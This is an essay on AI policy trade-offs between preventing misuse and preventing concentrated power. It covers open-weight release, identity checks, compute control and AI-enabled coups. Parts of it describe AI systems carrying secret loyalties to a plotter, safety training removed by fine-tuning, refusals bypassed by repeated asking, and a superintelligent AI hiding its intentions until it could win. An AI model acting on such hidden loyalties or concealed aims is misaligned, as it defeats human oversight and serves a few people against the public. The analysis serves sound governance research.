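# AI policies that reduce misuse but can concentrate power

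## How can one measure lower the risk of misuse and raise the risk of concentrated power?

AI misuse occurs when outsiders, such as criminals, terrorists or a hostile state, deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, especially through cyberattacks and biological attacks. Power concentration is a separate danger in which a government, company or small group uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check or reverse. Most proposals against misuse limit who can get powerful AI, which gives someone the power to decide who gets it. A single rule can therefore make a biological attack less likely and a dictatorship slightly more likely.

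An AI can be misused even when it works as intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes misuse as a case where the user supplies the harmful aim and the AI changes what that user can accomplish. The size of that change depends on the user's expertise, the task, the available tools and the model's reliability. Perfect obedience doesn't prevent misuse, so the remedy has to be control over who uses the system and for what. Google DeepMind's strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows this reasoning, using security, access restrictions, monitoring and safeguards inside the model to try to keep dangerous capabilities out of attackers' reach.

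AI affects political power mainly because it can replace people. Large projects today need many workers, as Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade those people that the project is at least acceptable, which they would not need to do if AI systems did the work. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar briefly defines the problem as a small group amassing huge and unchecked power over everyone else. Such power could be hard to undo, because strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting.

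Writers on AI risk tend to list misuse and concentrated power as separate dangers. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats catastrophic misuse and concentration of power as different families of bad outcome, though it notes that both can happen. Listing them separately hides how a remedy for one can increase the other.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training produces a large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests to use the model. Compute means the chips and data centers that train and run models. A gatekeeper is whoever decides who may use a model, a capability or compute.

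### Five measures and what they share

Most of the debate is about five kinds of measures. One is the know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which comes from banking and requires a provider to verify a customer's identity before serving them.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting open-weight models | Keeps attackers from running a dangerous model where nobody can refuse or stop them | Leaves the strongest models with the few companies that sell access |
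| KYC rules | Deny dangerous functions to people who fail or avoid the check | Let a company or agency decide who counts as legitimate |
| Monitoring use | Can expose an attack while someone is still preparing it | Lets whoever reads the records watch critics and rivals |
| Centralizing compute | Leaves fewer sites to guard and fewer places to train a dangerous model | Puts the means of building and running the best AI under one owner or government |
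| Licensing releases | Can stop a dangerous model before the public gets it | Lets the licensing authority favor some companies and punish others |

Every row combines fewer people holding a dangerous capability with more discretion for a gatekeeper, but in different proportions. Centralized compute drastically cuts the number of holders. Monitoring may leave everybody with access at first, but it works because the gatekeeper can withdraw that access. A license that applies only at release lets the developer keep using the model internally. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warns that some of the most serious future risks might come from such internal use. The public would meanwhile see only weaker models and know less about what the company can do.

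The measures also depend on one another. A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor requests, refuse them, slow a customer down or close an account. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 forum post, points out that most of these controls disappear once the weights are public. Nobody can recall a downloaded file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that bad actors can disable a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the matter as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and are irreversible. A KYC rule on a company's service therefore does little against an attacker who has downloaded an equally good model. A government that is serious about KYC or monitoring will come under pressure to restrict open weights too.

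Project Glasswing is a case in which one decision lowered the risk of misuse and raised the risk of concentrated power. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a model named Mythos that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their own systems first. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post from that spring, calls this a useful precedent because it strengthens defenders before attackers catch up. It also objects that one private company was choosing, by its own criteria, which infrastructure deserved protection and who could be trusted with a capability that might threaten a state.

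Two months later, this discretion passed to the White House. Anthropic had by then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and on June 12 Amazon alerted the White House to a way around them. The White House put both models under export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the models entirely because it could not manage compliance. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes these events as a drift of control toward a few companies and US agencies. It notes that the government had recently clashed in public with Anthropic over military use of Claude, which makes it reasonable to ask whether export controls meant for safety were also being used to discipline the company.

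The episode gives reason to ask that question but doesn't answer it. Nobody seized power, and a government that can overrule Anthropic is a check on the company. But the episode shows how much depends on the gatekeeper's judgment and how quickly one gatekeeper can replace another.

### How many should have access?

Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, described this tension in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their risk matrix covers four cases, in which no one, one actor, several actors or everyone has access to the most dangerous capabilities. For each case, it compares the risk of a coup with the risk of proliferation, the spread of those capabilities to people who would misuse them.

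If no one has access to an AI capability, it creates neither risk. If everyone has access, a coup is difficult because its intended victims have AI as good as the plotters', but terrorists have it too. If only one actor has access, terrorists are kept out, but nobody can match that actor. Both risks stay comparatively low when several actors have access, because anyone planning to take over faces rivals with equal tools, and the capability could leak from only a few places.

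The coup half of the matrix depends on how AI could help someone take over a country. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson first described coups without AI. In a military coup, officers convince the rest of the armed forces that the takeover has already succeeded. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Both kinds need many people to cooperate or at least stand aside, and AI could remove that need in three ways. With *singular loyalty*, AI systems in the army and government openly obey one person, such as the head of state. With *secret loyalty*, the systems appear to serve the institution but secretly serve whoever tampered with them. With *exclusive access*, one group has AI for strategy, persuasion or weapons design that nobody else can match.

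Restrictions on access contribute directly to the exclusive-access route. Davidson was less sure of this route than the matrix might suggest. He thought a leader could seize power with military systems loyal only to them and no special access, but found exclusive access alone "a lot less clear" as a path to power. Its most obvious use would be to get loyal systems installed, for instance by asking a superior AI for a political strategy or a way to hide the loyalty. Hadshar adds that outsiders would struggle to detect secret loyalties if one company's AI were far more sophisticated than theirs. On this account, giving fewer people access raises the risk of a coup largely because fewer people could notice or resist the plot. This is a weaker and more plausible claim than that a monopoly on AI leads to dictatorship.

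### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the two risks change with the number of holders, and they are not estimates.

Suppose each holder of a dangerous capability has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it and a 10% chance of joining an attempt to seize power. Suppose also that the holders decide independently and that the attempt succeeds only if all of them join. Davidson gave some basis for the large gap between the two probabilities when he told AXRP that few people want everyone to die, while very many want more power, and some of those will have a great deal of control over AI by default.

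If each of *n* holders independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 10% chance of joining a seizure of power, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that all of them join a seizure of power is 0.1ⁿ. Reducing the number of holders lowers the first risk and raises the second.

| Holders | At least one causes a catastrophe | All join a seizure of power | Sum |
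|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | almost 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 0 | 63% |

Cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to three removes nearly all of the danger. Cutting it from three to one lowers misuse risk by another 0.2 percentage points but raises coup risk by 9.9 points, so the further restriction does more harm than good. Whether access should be restricted therefore depends on how many holders there are now and how many would remain.

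The sum counts the two outcomes as equally bad and doesn't correct for the small overlap between them. The equal weighting matters little. The best number of holders is four if a seizure of power counts ten times as heavily as a catastrophe, and two if it counts a tenth as much.

The assumption that a seizure of power needs every holder is much more fragile. Davidson said that a plotter might succeed with 10% of military AI systems secretly loyal, provided the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. If any single holder in the example could likewise succeed while the rest stood by, the chance of a seizure would be 27% with three holders, compared with 10% with one. Extra holders would then increase the risks of both misuse and concentrated power. Several holders are safer than one only if they are able and willing to stop each other, and a policy that only counts companies does not account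 for this.

The holders may also not be independent. If there is a 2% chance that one authority commands all the holders and abuses that command, the sum for three holders rises from 0.4% to about 2.4%, and five-sixths of it comes from the authority. A government that could order every frontier developer to hand over its models might be such an authority. Adding holders doesn't reduce this part of the risk, because they would all answer to the same authority.

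Only limits on the authority can lower the 2%. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht therefore wants security measures that concentrate some power to also spread some, dividing it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. In the example, that would lower the 10% and raise the 2%, and no one has the numbers needed to judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

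### Why the number of holders will not stay put

The example assumes that a policymaker can set the number of holders, but for the capabilities that matter most for misuse, that number tends to rise whatever the policymaker wants.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains this by separating policies with frontier targets from those with fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems of the moment, whatever they can do, while a fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, but matching a level that some model has already reached quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

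A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the task, and that model stays good enough after better ones appear. Misuse therefore depends on a fixed level of capability, so restricting this year's frontier models limits misuse only until ordinary models become as capable.

Nonproliferation, the strategy of keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, takes its name from nuclear policy. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was still somewhat enforceable, because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. To show how AI differs, Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment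 plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more invasive and less effective.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers become able to build it, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

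The delay before open-weight models catch up gives a rough idea of how long a restriction on closed models can work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, used 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that open models trail the frontier by about a year. In June 2026 the Stimson Center cited researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of six to nine months. Both figures describe general ability, and the lag may be different for hacking or making pathogens. A ban on open-weight releases would lengthen the delay, but only among developers who obey it.

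Unlike misuse risk, the risk of concentrated power depends on how far one side's AI is ahead of everyone else's, so the relevant systems are always those at the frontier. An open-weight copy of last year's best model gives a terrorist everything that model could do last year, but it gives a parliament, a newspaper or a rival company much less against an opponent who has this year's model. Even equal access to models might not make power equal. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* raises the case where many people can download a strong model but only a few companies or governments can afford to run it at large scale. Control over compute would then concentrate power even though anyone could download the weights.

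These points make long restrictions look worse than short ones. As a capability gets cheaper, a gatekeeper has to watch more people to limit misuse, and doing so provides less protection. The authority to watch them may well outlast that protection. Toner favors temporary delay, which gives society an "adaptation buffer" to build defenses, but objects to permanent restriction.

Toner acknowledges that the argument does not apply to policies that target the frontier. Export controls on chips are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement, but they are a much more realistic way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Toner also does not promise that a delay will give society enough time. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, Toner would not like society's chances under either approach.

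### Is a coup just misuse by insiders?

Confining the word "misuse" to outsiders is a convention. A president who sends AI-controlled drones against protesters and an executive who plants a hidden loyalty in a military system are both pursuing harmful aims with AI that follows their instructions, which fits the description of misuse in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* One could therefore object that the whole contrast between misuse and concentrated power is artificial, and as a point about terminology the objection is correct.

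The convention is worth keeping because access controls work on people who need someone else's permission to use the AI. The people best placed to carry out an AI-enabled coup control access themselves, or command those who do. A president would pass an identity check, and a company's monitoring will not catch the executive to whom the monitoring team reports. Giving more power to whoever controls access also makes them a more valuable target, and *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* predicts that plotters will pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the most capable AI.

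An insider may also break no law until late in the process, whereas a terrorist who builds a pathogen is already breaking the law. Davidson thought that existing US law might permit military robots to follow the commander-in-chief's orders without any check on whether those orders were legal, although this would go against the Constitution's evident purpose.

So the remedies for insiders mostly give more people access to AI or information about it. Hadshar's list includes sharing the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors, where it is not. It also includes whistleblower protections, disclosure of what AI systems can do and how their owners use them, and training AI to follow the law. Almost none of these measures would slow down a bioterrorist, and careless sharing could help one.

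Some measures reduce both risks. Tight security at a developer protects model weights from theft and makes it harder for an employee to train a secret loyalty into a model. Hadshar is right that a trade-off does not always exist. It arises when guarding against insiders requires wider access to a capability that guarding against outsiders requires restricting.

Even there, people can know what a model can do without having access to its weights. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a compromise along these lines. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticize the people making decisions about them, and scientists could do safety research on the newest models, but terrorists would still lack the weights. However, the few who hold the weights would have to allow this scrutiny, and a holder planning a coup would have the strongest reason to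 refuse.

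## Should the release of open-weight models be restricted?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its defenses against misuse, because it can no longer screen requests, close accounts or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but removing them takes little work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Some open-weight models rarely refuse dangerous requests even without this extra training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading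 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Gomes objects that customers can also remove a closed model's safety training if the company lets them retrain it. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The objection is valid but limited, because OpenAI can inspect the examples a customer uploads and shut down the altered model, which nobody can do with a downloaded one.

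The same properties protect ordinary users from the provider. An organization can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and count on it not to change or disappear. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access to them. Anyone running downloaded weights, whether a company or a terrorist, would have kept their model.

### Four kinds of restriction

"Banning open weights" can refer to different measures, the most direct of which is a law against publishing weights above some level of capability. Such a law binds only the developers in its jurisdiction, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on December 3 and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.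 A US ban would have blocked Ergo's release but left the stronger Kimi available to attackers.

That would change if China adopted a similar rule, which is possible. In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But a rule about exported tools might not cover weights that a company posts for anyone to download.

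A narrower proposal would forbid US businesses to use Chinese open-weight models. It would do even less to prevent misuse, because criminals would ignore it, and many otherwise law-abiding people might too. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organization prohibited. The ban might serve other purposes, such as making the US less dependent on China.

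Governments could instead require tests for dangerous capabilities before release and block only the models that fail. If the tests are good, this keeps the most dangerous models from attackers and still allows the rest to be released. It also creates a gatekeeper, whose power depends mostly on how high the pass mark is and who can change it.

The last option, which needs no gatekeeper, is for a developer to remove dangerous material from the training data and then publish the weights as usual. Moonshot did this for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily in the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. The company removed both and kept the ordinary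 coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with a test that gives the model the source code and compiled program for software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint. The model has to break in and run code of its own choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Further training had therefore raised the score by 57 points, and removing the security material lowered it by less than ten.

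This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing data may work better against biological attacks, since a model can excel at programming without having been trained on much material about pathogens, but Moonshot's comparison covers only hacking. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

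### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model alarmed Silicon Valley because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese labs it suspected of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

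The industry responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 that Microsoft hosts and more than 200 companies and organizations signed. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep control of their data. On safety, they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights once released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

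Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not signed. Three days later he replied in a post that Anthropic published, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop bad actors, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

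The signatories and Amodei both oppose a ban on open weights as a category, and both think that open weights help competition and give customers control. Both also want targeted laws on distillation, although the signatories mainly fear that the laws will be too broad and Amodei that they will be too weak.

The main disagreement is over whether broad access favors defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favor attackers and gives biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years even in the best case. His best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up the delivery of COVID-19 vaccines to the public.

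The letter gives only cybersecurity examples and doesn't mention biological attacks, so both sides could be right. A company that finds a flaw in its software can write a fix within days, perhaps with the same model the attacker used, but a vaccine has to be manufactured and physically delivered. If the balance between attack and defense differs this much between the two kinds of attack, a single rule for all open-weight models will be too strict for cyberattacks or too loose for biological ones.

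A second disagreement is over how mandatory tests would affect open models. Amodei wants the tests to establish whether open release adds risk and whether developers can reduce it. The developer of a capable closed model can cite monitoring and account closures as reasons it is safe to sell, but an open-weight developer can't. Open models would therefore fail a test of risk after release sooner, as Scott Alexander points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Mandatory testing could then amount to a ban on the best open models, though not on all open models.

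Both sides also stand to gain from what they recommend. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to people who run open models, cloud companies such as CoreWeave rent out the machines, and many smaller signatories build products on cheap models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and says this was never the goal, but chip controls and action against distillation would hold back some of the same competitors. Axios reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and they signed after first abstaining. Mozilla and Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, signed too, and supporters of open models often cite analysis from both.

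### How much do open models help attackers?

The most direct evidence on biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

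The trial's result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but only about four or five people in each group finished, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Anyone can now download a stronger model than those the novices used, so the trial can't show that current open-weight models are safe to release.

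Researchers have measured hacking ability much more closely, often by estimating how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, since the gap grows daily until a better open model appears. Epoch AI uses its own indexes and reports its results in *Open-weight models* and, for hacking, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks.

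| Ability | Estimate by | When | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | about 4 months |
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | about 3 months |
| Hacking | AISI | models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | AISI | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

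All these gaps are shorter than the roughly one year given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The lag in hacking is longer than the general figures, which gives defenders more time, but Barry's estimate is based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, reached a similar view of the earlier GLM-5.2, judging it probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

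Six months is little time for defenders to find and fix the flaws in the world's software. Lawfare published an argument in June that advances in open-weight models had already made the debate over access to Mythos moot. On this view, the cybersecurity agencies of the US and its closest intelligence allies issued a call to action that month because they no longer believed anyone could limit such capabilities to benign users.

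Developers often publish a fix in a program's source code before the update reaches users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did this for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks worked with a single click, but an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

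It is less clear whether such abilities have led to much more actual harm. In early October 2026, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and had been out for more than a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence of a change. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert later largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software.

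The number of disclosures isn't decisive evidence either way, because it rises whether defenders or attackers find the flaws. Lambert's observation is evidence against the strongest predictions, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's claim that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals, but it covers only a few weeks and doesn't concern biology.

### Waiting for a first incident

Alexander accepts that open weights will probably cause harm but still recommends staying neutral for now. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that people in democracies resent even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then demand drastic action once the first part of it arrives. Campaigning for early restrictions therefore uses up a lot of political goodwill and usually fails. He thinks it's worth doing only if it would be too late to act after the first serious incident.

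Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI would be such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminals with open models would not hide for long. Hacking would do billions of dollars in damage, and the government would step in. Bioterrorism is more frightening, but most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the typical recorded attack killed nobody. AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough for the government to "go into panic mode and ban everything". Until then, Alexander would give defenders a chance to prove the pessimists wrong, because open weights are one of the few ways for people to own the AI they depend on.

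Alexander also raises the main objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that there might be no attempted attacks while AI helps only a little. But Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks that hacking alone would get the public's attention.

The reply is less convincing for weights than for a product that a company can withdraw. If an attacker needs six months to get from downloading a model to carrying out an attack, developers will have published another six months of better models by the time of the first incident. A ban could stop the next model but not those already in circulation, and the most dangerous of them might be well past the twofold stage. Waiting is reasonable for hacking, where harm comes quickly and often, but for biology it depends on an early warning arriving in time, and Alexander gives no evidence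 on how long that would take.

Waiting also risks concentrating power, because a law passed in panic may give officials more discretion than one that legislators debated beforehand, and it may never expire.

### Do open weights spread power?

A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that decentralizing AI power should be a policy goal in itself, comparable to antitrust, and that open-source AI is one way to achieve it. Two years later, there is some evidence to test this argument.

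Open models compete with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, though this count leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to end up in finished products.

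Open weights also make customers less dependent on the seller. In August, DeepSeek raised its prices for the text its models produce to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their former level. A customer using one of its open-weight models could in principle move the same model to another host, whereas customers of a closed model have to pay the higher price or switch to a different model.

The best open models take a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 40 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below. Developers also named high infrastructure or computing costs more often than any other problem, at 27%.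 Before the current generation of models, Georgetown University's CSET had warned that many people lack the resources to make much use of open weights.

These costs deter rivals more than attackers. A criminal who wants one working attack can rent the machines for a few hours. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, and the Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each. Keeping up with a leading AI company takes far more computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of global AI computing capacity since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. So publishing weights may spread the ability to do damage more evenly than it spreads political power.

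Users of open-weight models also depend on the few companies that release them. Interconnects describes the use of open models as "brutally concentrated" despite the many releases, and seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten come from Chinese developers. These companies can stop releasing weights at any time. OpenAI abandoned its early commitment to openness, and the French company Mistral, which began as an open-source lab, decided in 2024 to keep its Mistral Large model closed. If the remaining companies stopped, users would keep the weights they had, but those would fall further behind newer models every month. Alexander points out that people with an open model can use it but can't become a frontier lab.

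Open weights also don't reveal everything about a model. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can test the weights, which they can't do with a closed model, but a secret loyalty of the kind Davidson fears could still be hard to find.

Open weights are most useful against a gatekeeper who wants to cut people off from useful AI or overcharge for it. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with models that run on phones without a signal. No company or government can switch these models off, and models this small would pass any sensible test for dangerous capabilities. Open weights are a weaker check on an attempt to seize power, because the best open models are about three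 months behind the best publicly available ones, and the people attempting it may have a better private model and far more chips.

### US policy and tiered release

The US government first examined the question in detail under President Biden, whose executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for a report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024 and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended not restricting open weights for now, while the government collected evidence, watched for signs of danger and prepared to act on them.

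President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and that July the administration's AI Action Plan made encouraging open models official policy. Mozilla writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026. Under both presidents, the government has followed the first half of the NTIA's advice. The second half, deciding in advance what evidence would justify a restriction, has received less attention, although Amodei noted in July that the administration was moving toward testing models before release.

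*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release, in which a model's degree of openness depends on a risk assessment. Developers could share a capable model openly when they had credible evidence that its risks were manageable, and would restrict or withhold it when there was a credible threat of misuse. Tiered release fits the evidence better than a single rule for all open models, because most of them pose little danger and the few that might be dangerous are easy to identify by their capabilities.

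The scheme would have to test each model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals trained away, and compare the result with a baseline. Moonshot says it aims to avoid open releases that push hacking ability beyond what already exists, and it defends Kimi K3.1 Pro by noting that closed models released at least three months earlier are better at hacking, as Maier explains. By that standard, almost any capability becomes acceptable in an open model a few months after a closed model has it, even though only the closed model comes with monitoring. A better baseline is what attackers can already download. It would also give Moonshot a stronger defense, because Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test on which Kimi scored 81%. However, every careless release would raise this baseline and make the next release look harmless.

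Someone has to assign the tiers. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous, because no common standard exists. Leaving the decision to developers would preserve that problem, while giving it to a government would let officials block releases for other ends. A fixed delay would leave less to judgment. If a model crossed a published threshold, its developer would have to wait some months before releasing the weights, while defenders used the model to repair their systems. This is close to the temporary buffer that Toner favors. It would work better against hacking, where defenders can use the time, than against biological threats, where a few months would not be enough.

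A required delay also puts open models further behind the closed frontier by the length of the delay, but only models from the countries that impose it. If the US alone had required a six-month delay, Ergo would have trailed the closed frontier by about a year instead of six months, while Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been released on schedule.

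## Should access to powerful AI depend on who the user is?

A company that sells access to a closed model, or rents out the machines to train one, can check customers' identities before serving them. It can then turn away people on a sanctions list and keep banned customers from returning under another name. Criminals who have shown a passport also have more reason to fear that the police will trace them. But the company can't tell from a passport what a customer intends to do. Identity checks should therefore work best on services that few people need and whose dangerous customers are already known, and worst on tools that millions of people use.

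### Renting computing power

Rented compute is close to the favorable case for identity checks, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips at once and few customers want that many. In 2023, US cloud companies did not have to find out who was renting their AI chips, and Chinese organizations could remotely use the same chips that export controls kept them from buying. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a KYC scheme to close this gap.

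The scheme would apply only above a threshold, measured in the total computing operations a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at a customer's code or data. They would warn customers at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the check.

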